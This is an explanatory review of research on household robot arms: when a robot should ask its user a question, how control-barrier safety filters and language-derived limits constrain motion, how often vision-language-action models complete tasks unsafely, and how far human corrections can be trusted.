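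Google DeepMind already tests whether its models ask for help when uncertain, but uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when a robot should ask. The robot is most uncertain about the owner at a probability of 0.5, yet an answer is worth most at 0.1, where the two routes are equally good. The value of an answer also depends on how good the cautious route is. If going round were as quick as going over, it would also gain 1 point. The robot could then satisfy everyone that way, so the answer would be worth nothing.

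Asking is also useless if the robot can't act on the answer. The VLA pi-0.5, for example, mostly seemed to ignore the preferences in its prompt, so having it ask users for them would waste their time.

If the robot can act on the answer, and asking takes no time or effort, asking can't lower the result it expects. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this from the fact that the robot could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the robot chooses the best action from the same set before and after asking, and that its beliefs correctly predict how people answer. A robot that misunderstands what "I don't mind" means may well do worse after asking.

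### Simulating the answer first

A robot in a real kitchen isn't given the probabilities. REVOIR, a method proposed by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, estimates them with a language model. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation so far. It then proposes questions, simulates how a user with each of those wishes would answer, and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. It asks the best question only if the estimated result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the estimated result of acting now.

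The test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a text simulation of cooking tasks with over 230 objects. The simulated users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With no examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 per cent of new users' preferences. A system that always asked satisfied about as many, but REVOIR asked roughly an eleventh as many questions. When the prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

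A few well-chosen questions can therefore work better than many. But REVOIR still missed more than 40% of preferences, and its users were language models, which don't get tired of answering. The researchers also set the penalty for each question at only 0.0005, compared with a value of 1 for satisfying every preference. The system must have stopped asking mainly because it predicted no further benefit, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat an impatient cook.

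A second test used ambiguous factual questions instead of household tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that tried to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not this would improve the answer. On a small model, that version scored at most 0.54 out of 1, even when it asked up to nine questions per conversation. REVOIR reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions, so most of the extra questions were unnecessary.

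More capable reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model ask when it should. With an ordinary prompt and reasoning set above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, which substantially reduced its correctness. The researchers think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to what it assumed the user meant.

The same test shows when a robot can skip the question and wait for a correction. When the simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR on the small model needed only two to four questions and corrections combined, and quality did not drop. The other methods needed more questions and corrections than before.

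In the kitchen, the cook may be able to stop the arm before the cup reaches her laptop. If that reduces the loss from 9 points to 0.5, and the probability that she minds is 0.3, carrying the cup over the laptop has an expected result of 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. An answer is then worth only 0.15 points. But she can stop the arm only if she is watching and has time to react. If she is out of the room, the loss is 9 again and the robot should ask before it lifts the cup.

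### A target for how often the robot is right

Before a robot can calculate the value of asking a question, someone has to assign a number to how bad a mistake would be, such as spilling water on a laptop. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that avoids this step and needs only a target success rate. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that probably includes the right one.

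1. A language model writes four possible next steps, A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each letter a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

For example, if someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, both may pass the threshold. The robot then asks which bowl the person means.

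The threshold comes from a calibration step. The researchers collect 400 scenarios like those the robot will face and label the right option in each. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. For a target of 85 per cent, they sort the scores and take the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

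With this threshold, the right option passes in at least 341 of the 400 calibration scenarios. A new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its right option also passes at least 85 per cent of the time. This rate is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been collected, so Ren and colleagues make the threshold a little stricter to reach at least 85 per cent for 99 per cent of such sets. For tasks with several steps, they score each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step.

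The guarantee holds even with a worse language model, but the robot asks more questions. On the kitchen tasks, plans based on GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2L were right equally often, but the robot needed help in 86 per cent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67 per cent with PaLM-2L.

The table shows the results on real robots. In the first task, a robot arm that knew only some of a simulated person's preferences sorted toy food for that person, who liked healthy food. In the second, a mobile robot picked things up or threw them away in an office kitchen.

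| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Completed if it never asked | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 92% |
| Kitchen jobs, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% |

Asking made a large difference in both. But in the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan for 87 per cent of jobs and completed only 76 per cent. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the arm can carry it out. It also assumes that the text given to the model describes every relevant object and that people answer truthfully.

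The method's biggest weakness at a new site is that the calibration scenarios must resemble the ones the robot will meet there. If a manufacturer calibrates the robot among adults in an office, the guarantee no longer applies in a home with a toddler. The model may assign high confidence to a wrong option in a situation that calibration didn't cover, so that only that option passes the threshold and the robot doesn't ask. Ren and colleagues imagine collecting the scenarios with the user at home. That would be a lot of work for a new owner, since labelling 400 scenarios in their experiments took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

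Even under the right conditions, the guarantee holds only on average across all jobs. Suppose a tenth of the jobs involve knives. The robot could be right in 92 per cent of the other jobs and only 22 per cent of the knife jobs, and still reach 85 per cent overall. A misplaced apple and a badly carried knife each count as one error, whereas the value calculation would give the knife much more weight. A manufacturer could calibrate knives separately with a target of 99 per cent, but would need at least 99 labelled knife scenarios to compute a threshold.

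### When the arm can't do what she wants

Sometimes the robot understands the request but can't carry it out, and asking another question won't help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy give the robot a separate response for this case. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts what its cameras would see after each one. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in words, and another VLM judges which descriptions fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option.

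The robot uses conformal prediction to decide which entries to keep. If only one movement is left, it makes that movement. If several entries are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to steer the arm with a hand controller, and later trains on that correction.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the guarantee in a way that suits handling preferences. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo guarantees keeping at least one of them. The newer method is meant to keep them all, so the robot asks about every one instead of settling on the one its model ranks highest.

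It also makes the VLM list what the user might mean before judging the movements. In one example, the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A VLM tends to pick one of the movements if it judges them directly, but gives more weight to "none of the above" if it first has to consider that the user may be left-handed.

The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real arm, with 80 calibration examples and a target of 85 per cent. In one task, the arm put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or "dirty". The table shows the results for 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin".

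| Method | Successes out of 20 | Wrong movements chosen by the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's own movements, without a VLM | 7 | does not apply |
| A VLM chooses, without calibration | 10 | 8 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 13 | 2 |
| Calibrated, with questions and training on corrections | 16 | 4 |

The robot also correctly asked for physical help in the remaining five trials in the third row. Three extra successes in 20 could be luck, but together with the fall in wrong movements they suggest that asking helped.

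The method also needed less physical help than its rivals. In the cup task, people intervened for an average of 6 per cent of each run, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help because several copies of its controller disagreed. However, Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as a single time step of intervention, so questions add almost nothing to the total, even though a cook might have to put down her knife and think about the answer.

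The robot reached the 85 per cent target in the cup task but fell slightly short in simulation and in a block-insertion task, because the learned simulator modelled precise contact poorly. The researchers also had to recalibrate the system after training it on people's corrections, because the arm moved differently afterwards. This is a drawback for a robot meant to learn on site, since each lesson that changes its movements also makes its guarantee out of date.

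### What she usually wants and what is happening now

A robot also has to decide whether to ask about a general preference or about the present situation. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal without experiments, illustrates the difference with window blinds. A home assistant that has little information about someone could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches their desk. If it already has that information, it may only need to ask whether they are working at the screen now.

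In the kitchen, the robot might ask a general question, such as "Do you mind drinks going over your laptop?", or a question about the current situation, such as "Is this cup full?" The answer to the general question helps the robot set its weights, and the answer to the other gives it the value of a feature.

The general answer is more valuable because the robot can use it again, while the answer about the cup is useful only until somebody drinks from it. At a probability of 0.01, a general answer is worth 0.09 points for one trip, so the robot shouldn't ask if the penalty for interrupting is 0.5 points. Over ten similar trips, the answer could be worth as much as 0.9 points, so the robot should ask before the first one. The answer is worth less if the owner would object after the first trip anyway. A robot in a new household therefore has good reason to ask several general questions in its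 first days and far fewer later.

People may answer general questions too broadly. The cook may say that she doesn't mind drinks over her laptop because she is picturing a travel mug with a lid. Her answer could be right for most trips but wrong when the robot carries an open cup. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study, about half the participants had wishes about utensils that were more specific than a single general rule.

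An and colleagues also note that the same probability can have different causes. The robot may put the chance that she minds at 0.5 because it has never seen her react, or because it has seen her react 20 times and she minded ten times. In the first case, it should ask what she usually wants. In the second, she may have no fixed preference, so asking that won't make its prediction more stable. Asking about today's trip can still help if she has a definite wish today. If she doesn't care, the robot can take either route without asking.

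Some kinds of uncertainty don't call for a question. If steam briefly covers the camera, the robot can wait and look again. If the robot knows that two people in the kitchen want different things, asking them what they want won't resolve the conflict, and somebody has to decide whose answer counts.

### How much people mind

People buy a household robot to save effort, so frequent questions could defeat its purpose. In KnowNo's kitchen tests, the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of jobs. At that rate, a robot doing 40 jobs a day would ask about 27 questions. Asking would help it complete 25 more jobs in every hundred, or one more for every 2.7 questions, but most owners would probably switch off a robot that asked so often. However, the researchers included ambiguous instructions on purpose, so the robot should ask fewer questions on an ordinary day. Calibration also reduced the number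 of questions. A simpler method, which added options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reached a set level, asked in 81 per cent of jobs for about the same success.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how people felt about the robot's questions. Eighteen participants put away household objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that shared their view with a robot's software. In each of three rounds, they taught the robot facts about five objects, such as who owned a cup, what it was for and where it belonged. They either volunteered the information, answered questions while tidying, or answered questions afterwards. The robot could ask up to three questions per object, or 15 per round.

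To choose a question during tidying, the system had a language model give each gap in the robot's knowledge two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the person was doing and one for usefulness in later tasks. The system multiplied the scores and asked about the gap with the highest product, or asked nothing if every product was zero. It didn't repeat questions the person had already answered, and it postponed those they had recently skipped.

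Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the three ways of teaching. Whether the robot asked questions during the task or afterwards, people found it easier to know what it still needed to learn. They also had less trouble recalling the situation when they answered during the task. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked being asked during tidying as their first choice, although some said the questions interrupted them, and others preferred to finish before answering. A robot should probably let its user choose when to answer.

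These results weaken the objection but don't refute it. With only 18 people, the study could have missed a real difference in workload. Everyone also had to teach the robot in every round, so Hu and colleagues compared ways of teaching and didn't test a robot that asks against one that leaves people alone. Participants tidied in a one-hour laboratory session with no other household tasks to attend to, so the study doesn't show whether they would still welcome 15 questions after a month of daily use. And the questions were about what objects were for and where they belonged, which people can answer more easily than how close a knife may pass.

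A robot can also make its questions easier to answer by watching people first. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that compares the jobs a person does alone with those they ask it to do. It rates each job on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down or lifting, and learns which demands make the person want help. When the person makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry", the robot suggests suitable jobs to choose from. If someone always asks for help with high shelves, it might offer to take a piece of clothing down from the top of the dryer.

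Aliasghari and Nejat tested three laundry scenarios ten times each, using videos of a user with a clear pattern of needs. In 29 of the 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions matched that pattern and helped start the washing machine. When they removed the part of the system that learned the user's pattern, neither suggestion matched it in seven of the ten trials involving high reaches and six of the ten involving heavy lifting.

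No users judged the suggestions, and real people are less consistent than those in the videos. If someone carried her own basket because the robot was busy, the robot would wrongly learn that she likes to do it herself. The method learns which job to take on, not how to handle things while doing it. It is also slow, taking about a minute on average to produce the suggestions. Using less reasoning reduced this to a little over 20 seconds, but it also reduced the number of good results from 29 to 25. The robot could have asked her what she needed and heard the answer in that time.

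## How is a preference kept once the arm is moving?

Suppose the cook has told the robot that she doesn't want drinks carried over her laptop. The robot can store her answer as a penalty, which lowers the score of every route over the laptop, or as a constraint, which rules those routes out. Both usually lead to the same motion, but with a penalty the robot will still carry a drink over the laptop if that route is better enough in other ways.

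### Costs and constraints

Suppose a robot picks the route with the fewest penalty points. A route gets 1 point for every second it takes and 5 points if it carries liquid above electronics. The route over the laptop takes 4 seconds, so it gets 9 points. A detour of 7 seconds gets 7 points, so the robot takes it. Then somebody leaves a mixer on the counter and the detour grows to 12 seconds. The route over the laptop now has fewer points, although a spill would do as much damage as before.

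| Detour | Laptop as a cost | Laptop as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | Goes round | Goes round |
| 12 seconds | Goes over the laptop | Goes round |
| Blocked | Goes over the laptop, unless waiting costs less than 9 points | Waits |

A designer could raise the penalty from 5 points to 500, which would work until some detour took more than 500 seconds longer. But a learned penalty can also shrink, as the penalty for tilting the mug did when the cook pushed the arm down. A limit stored separately from the weights would not have changed.

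Constraints, such as the limits on force and speed in safety standards, work well for a site's rules and serious hazards but badly for mild preferences. If the cook would merely prefer that the robot keep the cup off her newspaper, she probably doesn't want it to wait half an hour when the newspaper covers the only free path.

### How a safety filter slows the arm

One way to enforce a stated constraint while the arm moves is a safety filter, a controller that changes a planned movement as little as possible to keep the arm from breaking the constraint. The filter checks only the planned movement, so it works whether that comes from a person with a joystick, an ordinary path planner or a VLA.

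Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which measures how much margin is left in state x. If the arm has to stay 0.3 metres from the cook, h is its distance from her minus 0.3. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −a · h(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and a is a positive number that the designer chooses. At a distance of 0.5 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres. If a is 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.2 metres per second, so the arm may approach her no faster than that.

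| Distance from the cook | Margin | Fastest approach, a = 1 | Fastest approach, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.025 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The permitted speed falls with the margin, so the arm slows smoothly and never crosses the limit. If it starts at 0.5 metres and always approaches as fast as the filter allows, it has 7 centimetres of margin after one second and 1 centimetre after three. A smaller a makes the approach gentler without changing the limit, so it can be used to make the robot more careful without keeping it farther away.

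At each step, the filter selects the permitted velocity closest to the planned one. If the plan at 0.5 metres is to move towards the cook at 0.35 metres per second and sideways at 0.1, the filter reduces the speed towards the cook to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The cook's movement also changes the margin. If she walks towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm has to back away at 0.3 metres per second to satisfy the condition. This works only if the filter has an estimate of her speed and the arm has room behind it.

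### A full cup and a dry sponge

To use a barrier function for the laptop, someone has to turn "not over the laptop" into a formula. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automated this with a scene map, a language model and a filter.

1. The system builds a three-dimensional map from about 50 to 200 images with depth information. It separates the map into objects and gives each one the best-fitting label from a fixed list of categories.
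2. It asks GPT-4o about the held object and each object in the scene. The model judges which spatial relations are unsafe, such as "above" or "under", whether the arm should be especially cautious nearby, and whether it may rotate what it holds. The system asks about each object and relation several times and takes the majority answer.
3. It turns the answers into barrier functions. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's measured shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits smooth surfaces around the result. The arm has to stay outside this column of air. Where the model advised caution, the system lowers the permitted speed of approach.
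4. The filter then corrects the arm's planned velocity 45 times a second.

For a cup of water and a laptop, the model's answers are "not above", "caution" and "don't rotate", but a dry sponge gets no such restrictions. In a demonstration on a table with 17 objects, the arm could carry the sponge over electronic devices and turn it freely, while the filter restricted the cup much more.

Brunke and colleagues measured the effect on a Franka arm that people steered by remote control. They did five runs for each combination of scene and object. The table shows the average share of time the arm was breaking at least one constraint, including collision constraints.

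| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The filter didn't slow people down either. In a small user study, they moved 132 bottles per hour with it and 120 without it.

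The zeros show that the filter worked, but they cover only violations of constraints the system had generated itself. Brunke and colleagues tested separately whether those were the right constraints, using a list of just over 50. When GPT-4o was asked about one pair at a time, it found 99 per cent of the listed constraints, but only 60 per cent of those it proposed were on the list. When it had to name all the constraints at once, the figures fell to 78 and 29 per cent. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until GPT-4o did well enough on this list, so it may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most of its errors, at least, were on the cautious side.

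Brunke and colleagues implemented the rule about keeping the cup upright as a penalty on rotation rather than a constraint, because a strict constraint could have left the filter without any solution. The penalty lowered the median speed at which the hand rotated by 75 per cent, which should prevent many spills but does not make them impossible.

### Limits that people add in words

GPT-4o can infer that water is bad for laptops, but someone has to tell it that the rug in the hall was a wedding present. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let people add limits based on this kind of personal knowledge while a robot is working. Their robots were wheeled and did not carry objects.

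When someone says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a VLM draws a box around that area in the camera image, and the system projects the box onto the floor plan. It then calculates the larger region of positions and headings from which the robot could no longer avoid the area. The filter lets the planner steer until the robot reaches the edge of this region, then takes over.

Santos and colleagues also gave an ordinary planner a high penalty for entering the same forbidden areas, so their study compares costs with constraints in practice. With this planner, the robot had a collision in a simulated home gym. In a simulated hallway, it slowed down, found no way round the rug and drove over it. A real robot went round the taped area but hit something else. The filter kept the robot within both the physical and the spoken limits in all three settings, though the real robot's trip took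 26 seconds, compared with 18 when it ignored the tape. The comparison is imperfect because the filter also allowed for errors in the robot's motion, which the planner ignored.

In one simulated scene, the system needed about three seconds to process a new instruction. An instruction given early enough worked, but when it came after 12 seconds, the robot was already too close and could only leave the area as fast as possible. An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in three seconds, so a cook who sees a cup heading for her laptop would still do better to push the arm away.

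The wording of the instruction also affected how much space the system blocked. Told to avoid the "floormat and weights", it blocked an area 0.83 times the size of the true one. Told to avoid the "exercise station", it blocked an area that was about four times too large and took up most of the room.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) extended the idea from forbidden areas to distances and speeds. GPT-4o translates each instruction into a form with fields for the type of limit, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. People can read and check this form. The robot finds the object with its camera, and the filter simulates many possible movements and scores each by its smallest margin to any limit. In 60 attempts to translate instructions, GPT-4o produced a correct form 52 times and a request for clarification the other eight times.

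The researchers tested each instruction five times in simulated homes, gardens and public rooms, with perfect sensors.

| Type of instruction | Example | Kept to the instruction | Also reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not going beneath things | Avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 92% |
| Keeping a distance | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 80% |
| Slowing down | Move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 90% |
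| Several at once | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 73% |
| Vague | Be extra careful near stairs | 100% | 60% |

The robot rarely broke an instruction, but it often failed to reach its goal when instructions were vague or combined. With vague instructions, it failed only by running out of time. In half of these cases it had marked too large an area as forbidden, and in the other half the filter kept overriding the planner even though a permitted path existed.

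Feng and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee, because their filter looks only a short way ahead. They argue that a short look ahead is enough for a robot on wheels, which can brake to a stop within a few steps. An arm carrying a full cup can also stop quickly, but the water may keep moving. Feng and colleagues describe physical handling, with its fragile objects, force limits and personal preferences, as an important but difficult next step. The evidence that spoken limits work therefore comes mainly from robots that drive. There is also evidence that filters work on arms, but it comes mainly from tests with limits that a language model inferred.

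### How often VLAs finish a task unsafely

A VLA has no list of limits to check, and the usual tests record only whether it finished the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks of two existing simulated benchmarks unchanged and checks the robot's recorded motions for eight kinds of violation. These include pressing on anything with more than 200 newtons of force, moving an object not involved in the task by more than 5 millimetres, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Each limit applies only where it suits the task, so the robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

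The table shows some of the 24 models, on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and on the kitchen tasks of the other benchmark, RoboCasa-365.

| Model | Benchmark | Tasks completed | Completed with a violation | Share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 10.8% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 24.0% | 25% |
| pi-0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 21.4% | 22% |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 17.0% | 17% |
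| pi-0.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 19.8% | 47% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | RoboCasa-365 | 53.6% | 24.6% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 46% |

In the kitchens, nearly half of these models' successes involved a violation, and the rate was no lower for more capable models. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many tasks as pi-0.5, but about the same share of its completed tasks involved a violation.

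The tilt limit is the closest match to the example of the full cup. The robot broke this limit in 47 per cent of the RoboCasa-365 attempts where it applied, counting both completed and uncompleted tasks. In the attempts where the robot broke the limit, the longest tilt typically lasted almost three seconds. The simulator contains no liquid and the limit is the same for every object, so these figures don't show how many cups would have spilled.

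The figures also depend on the limits Fan and colleagues chose. When they relaxed all the limits together, to 500 newtons, 5 centimetres and 30 degrees, the average share of successful attempts that broke a limit fell from 20 to 2 per cent on LIBERO and from 46 to 19 per cent on RoboCasa-365. Many of the force violations on LIBERO lasted a single step, a twentieth of a second, and the researchers warn that a simulator can get such peaks wrong. The RoboCasa-365 results are therefore stronger evidence than the LIBERO results. A trial with a small real arm also found violations in 4 of 26 successful attempts.

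Training can make violations less likely but, like a cost function, doesn't rule them out. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful attempts by pi-0.5 and trained the model to prefer the safe ones. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting position. On the tabletop tasks used for this trial, the average share of attempts without a violation rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent.

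*LIBERO-Safety*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is stricter, since any violation ends the attempt as a failure. It therefore can't show how often a robot completes a task unsafely, but it separates collisions from other failures. The researchers trained eight VLAs on 19,664 demonstrations without collisions. In the hardest tasks with a human hand in the way, the hand held an unfamiliar object. On these tasks, pi-0.5 succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts and collided in 10 per cent. A conventional planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87 per cent and never collided.

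So most of pi-0.5's failures there were not collisions. In failed attempts across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues often found that the arm had hesitated, swung back and forth until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. Ten times as many demonstrations per task helped only a little, reducing collisions from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent.

Cui and colleagues also applied a barrier filter to a VLA's output on a real arm. The arm, controlled by the older model pi-0, had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in between. It knocked the bottle over when run without the filter, but went round the bottle when the filter was on. A VLA usually produces a short series of movements at a time, so the filter adjusts the whole series together, which avoids jerky corrections. This was a single example, and the filter used only distances, so it would have kept the arm just as far from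 a brick as from the fragile bottle.

### Wrong limits and blocked arms

A filter enforces the limits it is given, even when they are wrong. If the prompt describes a full cup as an empty one, Brunke and colleagues' system may let the cup pass over the laptop without recording a violation. Their system also assumes that the scene doesn't change after mapping, so it has no limit for a laptop that somebody puts down later. Feng and colleagues report that missed objects and errors in the robot's estimate of its own position also lead to wrong limits. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the robot's interpretation of the scene and the instruction, where many of the mistakes happen.

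Unnecessary limits cause a different problem because they can block the arm's path. Suppose the cup has to pass between the cook and a hot pan that are 0.5 metres apart, and the arm must stay 0.3 metres from each. The arm would need a gap of at least 0.6 metres, so it stops in front of this one and stays there. If two-fifths of a language model's proposed limits are unnecessary, as in Brunke and colleagues' test, a crowded counter will have many such gaps. Strict limits may also make a task impossible. In one of Fan and colleagues' kitchen tasks, moving something from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every model broke at least one condition. They point out that this doesn't prove the violation was unavoidable, but it suggests that the limit or the task should be reviewed.

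As long as nothing else moves and the arm is within its limits, standing still satisfies the barrier condition. Once people move, standing still may no longer satisfy it. If the cook steps towards an arm that has the hot pan right behind it, the arm may have to back away from her and keep away from the pan at the same time, which no velocity can do.

When the filter Cui and colleagues used cannot satisfy every limit, it can break one slightly in return for a penalty. This turns the constraint back into a cost, though the filter can make that cost very high. Somebody then has to decide which limit the filter should break first. Brunke and colleagues' filter relaxes the limit on tilting first, so the arm could tip the cup to stay out of the space above the laptop. That may be the wrong choice when a full cup is right beside the keyboard.

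## How far can the human input be trusted?

A safety filter limits the arm's movements based on what the cook said, and a learned reward function is fitted to what she did, so her mistakes affect both. Most of the learning methods allow for some random error, but they also assume that people step in when the robot is about to do something wrong and leave it alone when it is doing well. Under that assumption, the robot can take a push as a sign that it was about to make a mistake, and take the lack of one as approval.

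### Skilled robots get more corrections than they need

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people from a university community. Each person supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and redirect it at any time. Every shape had one right hole, so the researchers could count mistaken corrections, which wouldn't be possible if the right action depended on personal preference.

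The researchers varied the robot's skill and how readable its movements were. The robot planned the correct action in either 25 or 75 per cent of 64 trials. It took an efficient path, an exaggerated one that revealed its target early (a "legible" path), or a misleading one that first headed for other holes. Ten people supervised each of the six combinations. The researchers told them the robot was learning and its successes would earn them extra money. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone got the full amount.

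Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the skilled robot and so overlook its errors. The opposite happened.

| | Unskilled robot | Skilled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong motions that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Right motions that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path still ahead at the correction, efficient motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path still ahead at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

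Their explanation is that people expect a lot of a skilled robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but with a clumsy one they wait until it is clearly about to fail. The two error rates are the most reliable of these findings. The timing analysis treats about 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made dozens of them, so its p-values are probably too low. Readable motion made no detectable difference to how accurately people judged the robot, but with ten people per group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

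This is a problem for a robot that learns from when a person pushes it. If the cook stops a skilled robot sooner than a clumsy one, the skilled robot will judge the same swing towards her laptop to be worse than the clumsy one would.

Silence is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues advise developers to be more wary of it when the robot is skilled, because they report that failures made up 7.1 per cent of the skilled robot's uncorrected motions and 4.1 per cent of the unskilled robot's. Those figures don't match the table. The unskilled robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes. At the rates above, people left about 5.4 of the failures and 15.7 of the successes uncorrected, so about 26 per cent of its uncorrected motions were failures. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for the skilled robot. Unless the error rates are wrong, the advice is backwards, and silence is good evidence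 of approval only when the robot is skilled.

People who put more physical effort into a correction tended to make it more precise, but the correlation was weak, so a hard push is a poor sign that the correction shows exactly what the person wants.

### When somebody else passes the message on

Sometimes the person with the preference talks to an intermediary that then directs the robot. *Pack It My Way* (Kotapati, Gao and Lin, 2026) compared two intermediaries, a human expert and a voice agent, in a study where 12 participants aged 19 to 40 taught a robot arm how to pack a container. With the expert, participants raised an open palm to stop the arm, then talked the expert through the placement while the expert steered by remote control. The voice agent accepted a single spoken instruction and turned it into a position using fixed keyword rules, without a language model.

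The three tasks were protecting a fragile object from a heavy one, packing tightly or loosely, and grouping related objects. The objects were identical in shape and mass, so "fragile" was only a label. After each correction, the researchers rearranged the other two objects and the robot placed the third on its own.

Participants used significantly fewer words with the voice agent in the protection and grouping tasks, partly because they had a card listing the phrases the agent accepted and could speak only once. Saying less didn't seem to make the placements much worse. For compactness and grouping, the corrected placements were equivalent to the expert's, within 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers couldn't show equivalence for protection, the task closest to careful handling.

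Eight of the 12 participants found the human and the voice agent equally easy to use. Five thought the human was more reliable, three thought the voice agent was, and four saw no difference. That split is too close to support much of a conclusion about people in general. On the protection task, participants were actually more satisfied with what the robot had learned through the voice agent, so satisfaction may be a poor check on whether the message got through.

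Rearranging the objects exposed a problem with grouping. Placement quality fell significantly when the robot had been taught through the voice agent, but not when it had been taught through the expert. The robot stored each lesson as a direction and a distance, so "group it with Object 2" might become "3 centimetres to the right of Object 2", which may be next to an unrelated object once the objects have moved. Compactness scores rose with both intermediaries, but this is weak evidence that the preference carried over. The score depends on the area of the triangle between the three objects, so three objects in a straight line get the top score however far apart they are.

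Kotapati and colleagues recommend that a voice agent show how it has understood an instruction and let the resident revise it before the arm moves. They would keep human experts for ambiguous or higher-stakes requests.

### Slips, surprises and changes of mind

Feedback can mislead a robot for several reasons, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

People make mistakes and get tired. Robots usually allow for this by using a noise model, such as the Bradley-Terry formula, and by asking again. If a cook answers wrongly one time in ten and her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Neither remedy works when people keep making the same mistake, and in that case the slack term in the coactive guarantee never shrinks either. The supervisors who were lenient with the unskilled robot made this kind of mistake. A better noise model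 could take account of the robot's own success rate, which the robot can roughly estimate.

There is little evidence on how tiredness affects how well people supervise robots. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study missed fewer corrections in the second half of the session than in the first, but they expected to be paid for good supervision and had nothing else to do.

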